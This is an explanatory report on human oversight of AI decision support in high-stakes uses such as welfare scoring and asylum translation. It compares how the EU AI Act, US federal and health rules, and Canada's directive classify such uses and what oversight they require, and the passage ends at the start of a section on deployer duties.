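# Human oversight of AI that supports high-stakes decisions

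## How the risks of decision support differ from those of everyday tools

Decision support is AI output that a person uses in making a decision, such as a score, recommendation, summary or translation. Welfare agencies use it to select claims for investigation, banks to assess loan applicants, employers to sort job applications, hospitals to suggest treatments, and immigration authorities to translate documents their staff cannot read. A decision is high-stakes when it seriously affects someone's rights, safety, health, livelihood or access to essential services. Human oversight means the arrangements by which people monitor an AI system and can correct, disregard or stop it. A reviewer does much of this work by checking the output before or after the decision takes effect. The affected person, whom the decision is about, is usually someone else and may never see the output.

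When a decision is fully automated, the software's output takes effect without human review. Guirguis (2026), in *Immigrants vs. Artificial Intelligence*, a student law note on US asylum, describes automated decision-making as a range from simple decision-support tools to fully autonomous models. In one of the note's examples, the tutoring company iTutor Group used recruiting software that rejected women aged 55 and over and men aged 60 and over. If the software had only given advice, a recruiter would have had both the application and the advice, and any decision to reject the applicant would have been the recruiter's.

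A program meant to support decisions can easily end up making them without anyone noticing. A recruiter who reads only the fifty applications that a program ranks highest makes a real decision about those fifty, but the rest are rejected on the program's ranking alone.

### In, on and over the loop

People who design oversight commonly describe the human's role by how closely it involves them in individual cases. Suppose a welfare agency uses software to flag benefit claims that look fraudulent, and a flag can lead the agency to suspend a payment.

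With a human in the loop, a caseworker approves each suspension before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the software suspends payments by itself while a supervisor monitors the cases and can halt or reverse a suspension. A human over the loop sets the rules, such as the minimum score that triggers a suspension, but doesn't handle individual claims. They also review how many claims the software flagged each month and in which districts, and how many suspensions were overturned on appeal.

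People in each position see things that the others cannot. The caseworker can see that a claimant's odd income pattern comes from seasonal farm work, but cannot know that the software flagged four hundred other farm workers the same week. The manager who reads the totals can see all of these cases and change the rule, but too late for claimants who have already missed their rent. The supervisor on the loop depends on the display, so a wrongful suspension that looks routine on the screen will go through. An agency can fill all three positions at once, and often has reason to do so for high-stakes decisions.

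Strictly speaking, only a person in the loop uses decision support, while people on or over the loop supervise automated decisions. But a caseworker who has to approve two hundred flags in a morning is only nominally in the loop, which an organisation chart will not show.

### A translation app and a benefits score

Most people's experience of automation comes from tools that are wrong fairly often but do little harm, such as a translation app used on a foreign holiday. A benefits risk score, by contrast, estimates how likely a claim is to be fraudulent or mistaken, and a caseworker consults it before deciding whether to pay.

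| | Traveller's translation app | Benefits risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of an error | The wrong dish, a missed bus | Weeks without income, or an accusation of fraud |
| Reversibility | Usually a minute's work: point, or ask again | An appeal, which may end long after the rent fell due |
| Who bears the error | The person holding the phone | The claimant, while the caseworker loses nothing |
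| Whether the user can notice it | Often, because the waiter looks puzzled or the wrong dish arrives | Seldom, because a wrong score looks like a right one |
| How many cases share the error | One conversation | Every claim with the feature that misled the model |
| Effect on the user's own judgement | Slight: the traveller already knows what she wants to say | Considerable: the score suggests whom to suspect |

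The same error rate can cause very different harm. If a translation tool is wrong 2% of the time, a traveller who translates fifty phrases in a week will get about one bad translation, which is a nuisance. An agency that scores 100,000 claims with the same error rate will get 2,000 wrong, and each of those errors affects a person.

The 2,000 are also unlikely to be a random sample. If the model misinterprets irregular earnings, its errors will fall on people with irregular earnings, month after month, in every office that uses it. Human officials make plenty of mistakes too, and they disagree with each other. Guirguis notes that two immigration officers can read the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions. That inconsistency is also unfair, but it means a claimant whom one official misjudges may get a better hearing from the next, whereas a second office running the same model will return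 the same score. An advantage of shared errors is that a single correction fixes all of them, provided somebody reviews enough cases together to see the pattern.

Feedback is the other large difference. The traveller learns of most mistakes within seconds. A caseworker who wrongly stops a payment may learn of it only if the claimant appeals, and many people who are ill, frightened or short of money do not. The lack of appeals is then mistaken for accuracy. Guirguis cites a lawsuit against the US insurer UnitedHealth that gives an idea of how many errors may go unnoticed this way. The complaint alleges that an AI tool wrongly denied elderly patients' care, and that federal administrative law judges reverse about 90% of the denials that reach them on appeal. This figure is an allegation, and it leaves out patients who never appealed. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so it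 cannot be applied to denials in general.

### The use sets the stakes

The column headings in the table each name a tool and a use, and the risk depends mostly on the use. If an agency adds up risk scores only to plan next month's staffing, a wrong score does little harm. A mistranslated menu, however, can seriously harm a traveller with a nut allergy who trusts the translation app. The law makes a related distinction between translation that only prepares a file and translation that influences the assessment.

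Immigration authorities already use consumer translation tools in official work. ProPublica's *Google Says Google Translate Can't Replace Human Translators* reported that US immigration officials had used Google Translate to vet refugees' social media posts. The manual it described covered only people whose spouse or parent already had refugee status. A draft internal review of a separate vetting pilot had concluded that automatic translation "was not sufficient". *Navigating Technologies in Asylum Procedures in Austria* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), by Angelika Adensamer and Laura Jung, reports that Austrian authorities said they use tools like DeepL, a commercial translator, for information about conditions in asylum applicants' countries of origin. Applicants have a right to a human interpreter in their personal interviews, but no rule governs automated translation in many other parts of the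 procedure.

A small error can seriously harm an asylum claim. Applicants often have little evidence beyond their own account, and officials test that account by comparing one telling with another. A discrepancy that would hardly matter to a holidaymaker can therefore look like a lie.

### "I" into "we", "father" into "boss"

Two cases of this kind have travelled widely, and both are worth telling with care about who said what.

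Rest of World's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (2023) reported the better-known case, which came from Uma Mirkhail, a translator with Respond Crisis Translation, a network that translates for migrants and asylum seekers. In 2020 Mirkhail was working with a Pashto-speaking refugee whose asylum claim a US court had denied. The woman had said in interviews that she went through a particular event alone, but her written statement seemed to say that other people were with her, and the judge treated the discrepancy as grounds for refusal. When Mirkhail checked the documents, she found that an automated translation tool had changed "I" to "we".

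The account is specific and comes from someone who says she read the papers. She is the article's only first-hand source, and the article cites no court record and names neither the tool nor whoever ran it. Later accounts do not resolve these points. In PBS News Hour's *Translation technology jeopardizes Afghan asylum-seekers* (2023), a translator whose identity was concealed described the same swap and outcome, but said the case was recent and the language was Dari. Either there were two such cases or the details of one changed in retelling. *Incident 532* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists US Citizenship and Immigration Services as the body that deployed the tool. The entry marks this as alleged, and the only report it lists, the Rest of World article, does not include this claim. Commentators, including the Lowy Institute, have continued to repeat the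 story without adding evidence.

The second case concerns a woman fleeing domestic violence who described abuse by "mi jefe", which literally means "my boss" but is also colloquial Spanish for "my father". According to Respond Crisis Translation's *The Guardian on Respond’s language rights interventions*, an AI tool translated the phrase as "my boss", and the authorities at first denied her asylum. Ariel Koren, Respond's founder, had told the story to The Guardian, and Futurism repeated The Guardian's account. Respond says that she and the Afghan woman eventually won their cases after its human translators stepped in. Again, no published record shows how much weight the decision-maker gave the mistranslation.

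The evidence for both cases comes from one organisation, which provides human translation and campaigns against unsupervised machine translation. That is no reason to disbelieve them, since asylum files are confidential and translators who repair damaged applications are best placed to find such errors. The mistranslations are plausible, but the claims that they caused the refusals and that a government tool produced them remain allegations.

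Oversight depends partly on who runs the tool. A third client of the network, a Brazilian man using the pseudonym Carlos, told Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, that he had filled in his own asylum papers while in detention. He cannot read or write, so he spoke Portuguese into a tablet and an app translated. The app got the names of his city and state wrong and reversed sentences. His translator believes these mistakes led to the refusal of his early attempts to win release. Because the applicant was the user, even an excellent agency procedure for reviewing its own software would not have covered the app.

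Nobody has established how common any of this is. Context found the extent of official use unclear, and the US agencies it asked did not reply. Both Context and Rest of World give a figure of 40%, but neither figure is a measured error rate. In Context, Koren reports one translator's estimate that machine translation had caused problems in 40% of the Afghan cases he had worked on. In Rest of World, a member of the network's Afghan team predicts that if "we rely on machines", at least 40% of decisions on asylum applications would be incorrect.

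### How accurate translation models are now

The pronoun error dates from 2020 or earlier, and machine translation has changed a great deal since. The best public measure is the annual competition of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 round, in which professional annotators marked the errors in each translation and, for most languages, scored it from 0 to 100. The organisers deliberately picked difficult texts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led or tied the other AI systems in 14 of 16 language pairs, and in 10 of them it also matched or beat the human translation. From Czech into German it scored 90.7, against 82.8 for the human version.

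Models have also improved since then. *North Small Translate* (2026), a paper from the AI company Cohere, describes an older standard test, from English into 55 languages and dialects, as mostly "solved" by the top systems. So a leading model now translates ordinary prose between well-resourced languages about as well as a competent professional working at normal speed. The comparison doesn't show that models match a sworn translation for a court, because Kocmi and colleagues point out that their human translations did not necessarily get that level of checking.

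"Well-resourced" refers to the amount of digital text available for training and has little to do with the number of speakers. Pashto has some 45 to 55 million speakers, yet *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) places it at 1 on a scale of digital resources that runs from 0 to 5. Among languages with less text, results in the 2025 competition scattered widely:

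| From English into | Best AI system | Human translation |
|---|---|---|
| Bhojpuri | 94.9 | 92.6 |
| Estonian | 78.8 | 83.1 |
| Icelandic | 77.6 | 87.5 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 77.0 | 78.5 |
| Maasai | 9.8 | 9.6 |

Scores are not exactly comparable across rows because different people rated each language. Kocmi and colleagues call the Maasai output "largely unusable", and systems often produced Swahili instead. The human translation did no better, which suggests a problem with the measurement too. The Maasai raters barely agreed with one another (a correlation of 0.17, where 1 would be perfect agreement). *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) finds that agreement between human judges drops severely for low-resource language pairs more generally. An agency working in such a language is therefore likely to have a worse tool and a less reliable estimate of its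 quality.

Automatic quality scores are not a reliable safeguard, because they can rank a fluent text above a correct one. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) collected candidate translations from seven models and used automatic scoring to choose the best one for each of 3,277 documents. A language check then flagged 154 of the chosen translations as being in the wrong language. Nine of those were false alarms involving Indonesian, but 54 of the 198 documents meant to be in Kazakh were not, and nearly all of those were in fluent Russian. The seven models included small, weak ones, so these figures don't show how often a leading model makes this mistake.

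*Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026), the hardest recent test, is closer to the asylum cases. It contains 3,456 short inputs across 109 languages, all chosen because at least eight of ten systems failed on them while a human succeeded. Each comes with written rules describing the mistake to look for. On the part used for scoring models, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed about 40% of the examples, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol about a third and Google Translate about 2%. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues stress that these figures describe performance on inputs chosen to expose failures, not on typical text. But a small detail can be enough to cause a failure. One English sentence reports that two new nurses share the men's 100-metre world record. All three systems translated it into Czech with the feminine word for "nurse", although the record shows that the nurses are men.

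In a further trial, Zouhar and colleagues gave the models the rules in advance, and the average pass rate rose from about 7% to about 90%. When the models had to write their own rules first, it reached only 13%. They could mostly produce the right translation once someone had pointed out the trap, but they rarely identified it themselves. An interviewer who knows that "jefe" can mean a father could add that to the tool's instructions, but someone who knows that much Spanish has little need for the tool.

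There is less evidence on the languages in the Afghan cases. The 2025 human evaluation did not cover Pashto or Dari, and all but three of its language pairs tested translation from English, whereas an applicant's testimony has to be translated into English. Respond Crisis Translation's *Lost in AI mistranslation* reports a 2025 study with the research group Taraaz, in which linguists made 655 evaluations of three models' answers to questions that refugees ask. The answers were worse in every other language tested than in English, with the widest gaps in Kurdish Sorani and Pashto. The study tested advice rather than translation, newer models have since replaced the ones it used, and Respond is not a neutral source. Still, the findings are consistent with the competition results. It would be wrong to present the "I" and "we" error as typical of leading models today, but nobody has shown that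 it no longer happens in Pashto.

### Trusting the output too much or too little

Better tools make fewer errors, but reviewers still have to find them, and a wrong output can read as fluently as a correct one. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without enough scrutiny. A caseworker who sees a high risk score before opening the file may read an ordinary gap in employment as suspicious, and sincerely report having reached that view alone. Under-reliance is the opposite tendency, giving an output less weight than its accuracy deserves. An official who was once embarrassed by a bad translation may discount the next ten good ones, harming a truthful applicant. The same person can make both mistakes, accepting a wrong score that fits a hunch and dismissing a correct one that does not. Researchers have measured both tendencies in trials, and the results bear on whether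 adding a reviewer improves decisions. Both matter much less for a traveller using a translation app to order a meal, where a mistake means getting the wrong dish.

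## Deciding whether a use is high-stakes

The stakes depend more on the use than on the tool, so an organisation has to classify each use separately, and should do so before it plans any review. Four sets of rules use different criteria. The EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses and then exempts some minor tasks within them. US federal agencies consider how far a decision rests on the AI's output. Under a US health regulation, the classification depends on the kind of text a machine has translated. The Canadian government scores a system's likely effects on a scale of four levels. An organisation that isn't subject to any of these rules can still use their criteria.

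### The EU list and the intended purpose

A system can be high-risk under the AI Act in two ways. The first covers AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment. The second, in Article 6(2), covers the uses listed in Annex III and is the relevant one for welfare, credit, hiring and asylum. Annex III spans eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and asylum, and justice and democratic processes. A system in one of these areas is high-risk under Article 6(2) only if its particular use is listed, such as evaluating whether someone is eligible for public benefits or helping an authority to examine an asylum application.

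The most detailed guide to the list is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. It is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Businesses had until 23 July to suggest changes, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's briefing *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), which warned that the exemptions could be narrower than many providers expect. The Commission plans to adopt the final text by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor. It does not appear to have done so by late November, although the evidence is weak. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, mentions no adoption among that month's developments. The rules for Annex III uses apply from 2 December 2027, according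 to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), so anyone who classifies a system now should check the result against the final guidelines.

Classification begins with the system's intended purpose. The provider, the organisation that develops or sells the system, sets this purpose in its instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documents. The provider has to classify the system before putting it on the market, so a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it.

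Under the European Commission's draft, if a company presents a general-purpose system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as part of the system's purpose, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the rest of the marketing contradicts it. For example, a chatbot company could not rely on terms that forbid recruitment uses if its website shows a happy customer using the chatbot to rank job applicants.

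Small differences in purpose can determine whether a system is high-risk. A model that rates a person's creditworthiness is high-risk, but a bank's model that rates companies from their balance sheets is not. A system that predicts how many people will arrive at a border next month is not on the high-risk list as long as nobody applies its results to identifiable travellers. A private contractor that examines asylum files on an authority's behalf falls under the same rules as the authority.

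### Four exemptions for minor tasks

Some software that helps with a listed use has very little influence on the decision. Article 6(3) therefore lets a provider take a system out of the high-risk class if the system meets any of four conditions. The examples below come from the Commission's draft.

| Condition | A task that can qualify | A change that would end the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Filing visa documents in fixed folders and marking exact duplicates | Labelling documents as more or less useful |
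| Improving the result of completed human work | Correcting the grammar of a finished decision | Adding reasons that the official did not give |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Checking closed files for departures from earlier practice | Proposing outcomes in live cases |
| Preparatory task | Giving a benefits official the relevant legal provisions | Recommending how to decide the claim |

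A system that meets the conditions for exemption faces no further test of whether it is dangerous. The European Commission compensates by reading the conditions narrowly, since they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. It also reads them in light of their common purpose of exempting systems that do not materially influence the outcome of a decision.

A small difference in what a tool does can determine whether it qualifies for the exemption for narrow procedural tasks. Suppose an asylum official has two statements by the same applicant. Software that highlights every difference in wording performs a narrow procedural task. If it also marks some differences as credibility concerns, it loses the exemption because it is evaluating the evidence. A tool that checks whether a visa form is complete can also qualify, unless it uses the form's contents to choose a faster or slower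 procedure.

The condition for patterns in past decisions lets AI do the most. A system may compare an official's assessment with earlier ones and prompt a second look, but only after the official has completed the assessment. A person must then reconsider the evidence along with the system's result. The software also has to give information about the discrepancy, because a warning alone would leave that person with little to review.

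A task is preparatory only if it comes before the assessment and its possible effect on that assessment is very low. Indexing, searching and linking files are the standard examples. An output meant to inform an official's assessment can count as preparatory if it gives general background, such as a list of relevant laws, but not if it evaluates or recommends an outcome in the particular case.

Providers decide whether they qualify for an exemption. They must document which condition applies and why, and enter the system in an EU database, where prospective deployers can look it up. Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act, can overrule the provider and impose penalties if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules. An exemption removes the high-risk duties of both provider and deployer, including human oversight. For example, an agency that buys an exempt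 summarising tool has no duty under the high-risk rules to have anyone check the summaries.

### Profiling and linked components

None of the four exemptions applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, finances, reliability or likely behaviour. The benefits risk score from the previous section does this, so it would remain high-risk even if the supplier called it a triage aid and a caseworker made every decision.

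A system can handle personal data without profiling people. Sorting them by age or sex, for example, need not be profiling, because it involves no prediction or judgement. The people profiled also need not be the applicants. The European Commission's example is a recruitment tool that looks for departures from company policy but also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. The tool might otherwise have qualified as a detector of past patterns, but profiling the recruiters rules that out.

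A provider also cannot avoid high-risk classification by splitting a system into parts. In one of the draft's examples, AI calculates how often travellers on different routes overstay their visas. A conventional rules engine, which is not AI, then applies those rates to named travellers and sends some of them for extra checks. Neither part is high-risk alone, but the Commission treats them as one high-risk system because together they assess the risk that a particular person poses. The same approach applies to AI agents that carry out linked actions towards a high-risk purpose.

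This rule could matter for errors like the change from "I" to "we" in the Afghan asylum case. A translation engine and a tool that highlights differences in wording may each be exempt. But if an authority runs two translated statements through the comparison tool, the translation engine's mistake can appear as a discrepancy in the applicant's story. An authority that connects such tools should classify the whole chain. A component can keep its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and its outputs do not materially influence the examination of the case.

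### The US federal test: a principal basis for the decision

In April 2025, the White House budget office defined "high-impact" AI for US federal agencies in memo M-25-21. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action that has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. This includes effects on health and on access to education, housing, credit, employment and government services.

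To apply the test, an agency can identify the decision, ask whether its effect is serious enough, and then ask how much the decision rests on the AI's output. Suppose a housing agency uses one model to predict how many applications it will receive and another to rank the applicants. The forecast may influence staffing, but it is not a basis for refusing anyone a home. The ranking might be a basis for refusal, particularly if there are only enough homes for applicants near the top.

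The memo also lists purposes for which AI is presumed to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, law enforcement's risk assessments of individuals, and decisions on applications for important federal benefits. Agencies therefore don't have to argue each obvious case from scratch, but a use that is not on the list can still meet the definition.

The definition needs care when applied to translation. M-24-10, the 2024 memo that M-25-21 replaced, presumed an effect on rights when AI translated official communications to which the reply would be legally binding, or when live machine interpretation directly informed an agency's decision and no competent interpreter was present. An agency applying the newer memo should check the current list for its own use and then turn to the definition. An official who cannot read an applicant's Pashto has only the translation. If the case depends on a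 sentence in it, the translation is hard to distinguish from the basis of the decision, even though it contains no recommendation and one could say that the official bases the decision on the applicant's words.

### The US health rule: the text itself

US health regulation avoids this problem by looking at the text and not at the later decision. The rule, 45 CFR 92.201(c)(3), dates from 2024 and implements the anti-discrimination section of the Affordable Care Act. It binds hospitals, insurers and others that receive federal health funding. A qualified human translator must review a machine translation in any of three situations:

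- the text is critical to the rights, benefits or meaningful access of a person with limited English;
- accuracy is essential;
- the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

Any one of these conditions is enough. Instructions for taking a blood thinner may use short, plain words, but accuracy is essential. A notice about an appeal deadline is critical to a patient's rights even if it contains no medical terms. The hospital does not have to determine whether the translation was a principal basis for a decision.

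The rule is also more specific than the others about the reviewer. A qualified translator must have shown proficiency in writing and understanding both languages and be able to translate accurately and impartially, so a nurse who speaks some Spanish does not necessarily qualify. This clarity comes with a narrow scope. The rule does not help a patient when an English-language model wrongly ranks her as a low priority, and it does not apply to immigration authorities.

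### Canada's four impact levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers federal systems that make administrative decisions, or assessments related to them, wholly or partly by automation. Before using such a system, a department completes a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The answers produce a score, which places the system at one of four levels:

| Level | Share of the maximum score | Typical effect | Who may decide |
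|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, brief and reversible | The system may decide alone |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | The system may decide alone |
| III | 51–75% | High, ongoing and difficult to reverse | A human must make the final decision |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, perpetual and irreversible | A human must make the final decision |

Reversibility and duration therefore matter more here than in the EU list, where a use is either listed or not. A system that wrongly delays a fishing licence by a day could fall into a low level, while one that helps decide whether someone must leave the country should fall into a high one. These levels are useful to organisations elsewhere, because "high-stakes" otherwise covers everything from a short payment delay to deportation.

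Safeguards can lower a system's impact score enough to change who must make the final decision. The questionnaire also covers safeguards, such as whether staff can override the system, and a department that earns at least 80% of the available points for them gets a 15% reduction in its impact score. A system with a raw score of 54% would drop from Level III to Level II, where the directive no longer requires a human to make the final decision. Good safeguards should earn some credit, but the ability to override the system is of little use to someone whose case no official looks at. A department whose score is close to a boundary should consider the raw score too.

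### Whether human review can change the classification

The European Commission gives human involvement almost no weight in deciding whether a system is high-risk. A program that ranks job applicants has the same purpose even if a recruiter approves every rejection. The provider may cite human involvement only as evidence that the software's own task is procedural or preparatory, or that the software improves work a person has already finished.

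Human oversight does not take a system out of the high-risk class. The Act requires oversight because a system is high-risk, so if oversight could change the classification, it would also remove the legal duty to provide oversight. The Commission also notes, in discussing lie-detection tools at borders, that an output may sway the decision through automation bias even when a human makes the final choice.

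The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) gives more weight to human review. Under its reading of the federal test, an AI output might not count as a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews it, evaluates it and adopts the result as their own. If a manager reads an applicant's full file, forms a view and then consults an AI assessment that matches it, it would be odd to say that the decision rests mainly on the AI.

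Part of the disagreement comes from who classifies the system and when. An EU provider classifies it before sale, without knowing how long its customers' staff will spend on each case. A US agency classifies its own use and can find out how its officials work. OPM's approach is reasonable to that extent, and it fits a test that depends on what the decision is based on.

The weakness of OPM's reading is that independent review is hard to prove. If an official agrees with 495 of 500 recommendations, the tool may be very accurate or the official may have stopped reading the files, and the signatures look the same either way. An agency that relies on OPM's reading should have other evidence, such as a record of what officials concluded before they saw the output. Without such evidence, it is safer to follow the Commission's approach of treating the use as high-stakes first and then checking whether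 the reviewer helps.

### One translation engine in several settings

Suppose a public body, a hospital and an asylum authority buy the same translation engine. The public body uses it to translate a web page of office opening hours, the hospital a surgical consent form, and the asylum authority an interview transcript. The asylum authority then adds an AI tool that summarises the translated transcript and another that scores the applicant's credibility. The table applies each scheme as though the organisation were in the relevant country. Where the rules do not name the use, the entry is a judgement about how they would probably apply.

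| Use | EU AI Act and draft guidelines | US federal memo | US health rule | Canada's directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening hours on a web page | Not a listed use | Not high-impact | Review unlikely to be necessary | Outside its scope |
| Surgical consent form | Not a listed use | Arguable at a federal hospital | Human translator must review | Outside its scope |
| Asylum interview transcript | Exempt as preparatory | Arguable, and stronger if the official cannot read the original | Does not apply | Arguable as part of an assessment |
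| Neutral summary of the transcript | Exempt as preparatory | Depends on whether officials rely on it | Does not apply | Probably in scope if it supports the assessment |
| Credibility score | High-risk | High-impact if the decision rests on it | Does not apply | In scope, probably at Level III or IV |

The rules differ most on the consent form. Translating the form falls outside the EU's Annex III because it does not evaluate the patient or decide who gets treatment, but it meets all three conditions for human review under the US health rule. A mistranslation could lead a patient to agree to an operation she would have refused, so a European hospital would be unwise to treat the form as harmless just because the AI Act does not list it. Laws on patient consent also still apply.

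A web page can also move between categories when its content changes. A translation of "Closed on Sundays" doesn't need a qualified translator's review. But if a US hospital adds instructions for applying for free care, the text becomes critical to patients' access to a benefit, and the hospital must have a qualified human translator review the translation.

The credibility score is the easiest case to classify under the EU rules. The Commission considers software that judges the plausibility of a personal narrative to be helping examine an asylum application, which is a listed use. The score also uses personal data to evaluate the applicant's reliability, so it would normally count as profiling. If the score came from the applicant's voice or facial movements, it would fall under a separate entry for polygraphs and similar tools.

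Adding the score also affects how the translation and summarisation tools are classified. Each may be exempt as a separate tool that only prepares the file, but once the authority combines them in an assistant that translates the interview, summarises it and scores the result, they belong to a single high-risk system. Even if the translation is as accurate as before, its errors now affect a judgement about whether the applicant is telling the truth.

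### Is a translated interview only preparation?

The European Commission names three tasks that can count as preparatory in asylum cases: transcribing interviews, translating the transcripts and producing neutral summaries. A tool loses the exemption for preparatory tasks if it advises on next steps, suggests outcomes, assesses credibility, connects the applicant's statements to the legal criteria, or adds anything the applicant did not say.

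There is a case for this exemption. Translating and summarising are necessary whether a person or a machine does them, and human interpreters make mistakes too. Delay also harms applicants, who may wait months for a decision. A neutral summary can help an official find the relevant part of a long interview, and the full transcript remains available. Before selling a product, a provider can also determine whether it converts evidence or judges it. If every tool that touched an asylum file were high-risk, authorities would have to apply the same duties to a transcription program as to a credibility score. Asylum law, data protection law and the right to appeal apply whether or not a tool is exempt.

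The UK Home Office's 2025 evaluation of AI in asylum decisions tested a tool that summarized interview transcripts for caseworkers. The tool saved them about 23 minutes per case, but 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript, and the Home Office removed those summaries from the pilot. The AI Act did not govern this trial because the UK is outside the EU, but an authority in the EU could buy a similar tool and treat it as exempt.

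The 9% figure combines false statements with missing references, and a missing reference may only slow the caseworker down. It also doesn't measure how many asylum decisions were wrong, since a caseworker could notice a bad summary and return to the transcript. Newer models may make fewer errors, but at the same rate an agency that produced 10,000 summaries would have 900 faulty ones, and nobody would remove them unless someone had the job of finding them. If officials use the summary to decide what to read, that error rate is hard to reconcile with the condition that the possible effect on the assessment be "very low".

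"Neutral" describes what the provider intends, but every summary leaves things out. Suppose an applicant mentions in one sentence that the police came to her brother's house, and the tool omits this because it looks minor. The tool hasn't recommended a decision or made anything up, but an official who reads only the summary may never ask about the visit, which could have been the best evidence that she was in danger.

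A translation is harder for an official to check than a summary. An official who doubts a summary can read the transcript behind it, but checking a translation requires knowing the language or finding someone who does. Translation also fits poorly with the draft's account of preparatory work. Under that account, an output that informs the official's assessment is supposed to be general or supplementary information, but a translated interview is specific to the applicant and is often the main evidence in the case. An engine that changes "I" to "we" also introduces an element that the applicant did not state, which is one of the things that end the exemption. It is unclear whether an accidental change counts, because classification depends on what the provider intends the system to do.

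The exemption is most defensible when the official reads the full transcript, the authority keeps the recording, and the applicant can correct the record with an interpreter's help before the decision. It is much harder to defend when the translation or summary is all that anyone reads. The Act's classification does not directly capture this difference, since two authorities can use the same exempt product in these different ways. An asylum authority should therefore treat machine translation of testimony as high-stakes in its own procedures, even if the product is legally exempt. It should treat summaries the same way if officials no longer read the original material.

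### Questions for a deployer

A classification applies to a particular use, so it can become outdated even if the software does not change. In the EU, a deployer that gives a system a new, high-risk purpose may take on the legal obligations of a provider. This could happen to an office that buys a translation tool for its public website and later uses it to compare asylum applicants' statements for signs of lying. The European Commission warns that organisations may also take on these obligations if they substantially modify a high-risk system or put their own name on one.

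These questions can help a deployer decide how to classify a use, and when to do it again:

1. **What decision will people make with the output, and about whom?** "Translation" describes a tool. "Translating the testimony on which we decide asylum claims" describes a use.
2. **Does an applicable law list this use or this kind of text?** If the provider relies on an EU exemption, the deployer should find the entry in the database and check that the stated purpose matches its own.
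3. **Does the output convert information or evaluate it?** A score, ranking, warning or recommendation needs closer attention than a change of format. If the system evaluates a person from their data, the EU exemptions are unavailable.
4. **Where does the output go next?** The deployer should follow it through every other tool until it reaches the person who decides, and classify the combination.
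5. **Could the official decide without the output, and check it against the original?** If not, the decision probably rests on it, whatever the procedure manual calls it.
6. **How serious is a wrong output, how long does the harm last, and who would notice?** A use that no law lists can still be high-stakes on this test.
7. **What has changed since the last classification?** The deployer should classify again when it changes the purpose, the people affected, the type of output or the connected tools, and when the rules themselves change. It should also do so when staff begin to rely on an output in a new way, for example by reading the summary and no longer opening the transcript.

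## What the law requires of human oversight

Some laws require a person to oversee AI whenever its output feeds into a serious decision. Others apply only when no person is meaningfully involved, so they don't cover decisions that a person genuinely reviews. If a welfare agency has a caseworker check its risk scores, that check may therefore satisfy the first kind of law and exempt the agency from the second.

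As of December 2026, the EU's most detailed oversight duties are law but do not apply until December 2027. The European and British data protection rules that already apply are shorter and cover fewer cases.

### What the provider must build

Article 14 of the AI Act mainly binds the provider, who has to make oversight possible before any customer uses the system. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as it has stood since July 2026.

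Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their screens and controls, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under paragraph 2, this oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in intended use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse. Foreseeable misuse matters for decision support because a provider that sells a score as one factor among several can expect some busy caseworkers to treat the score as the answer.

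Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build them into the product, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider could build a screen that hides the risk score until the caseworker has recorded a first opinion, or instruct the deployer to have a second official read every refusal.

Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable the people overseeing it to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

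- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to detect malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system informs or recommends a human decision;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decline to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

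The article requires that people be able to do all of these things, but it doesn't set a minimum for how often they succeed. A provider could argue that an override button and a warning about automation bias are enough, even if reviewers never use the button. A stricter reading is that people cannot "effectively" oversee a system if they routinely miss its errors. The courts have not had to choose between these readings because the duty does not apply yet.

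### Two people for a biometric match

Paragraph 5 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, which typically means recognising people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. For example, a camera system might search a crowd for a wanted person. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't cover software that only checks whether a traveller matches her own passport photograph.

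The Act's preamble makes this requirement easier to meet. One of the two people may be the system's operator, and it can be enough for the system to log both confirmations automatically. The paragraph does not require the second person to work without knowing the first person's answer, although a deployer could arrange that.

The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could lead to an arrest or a refused claim, if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A police force cannot make that judgement for itself. Article 26 also forbids law enforcement authorities from taking a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone solely because a system identified them after the event, for example from recorded footage.

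### What the deployer must do

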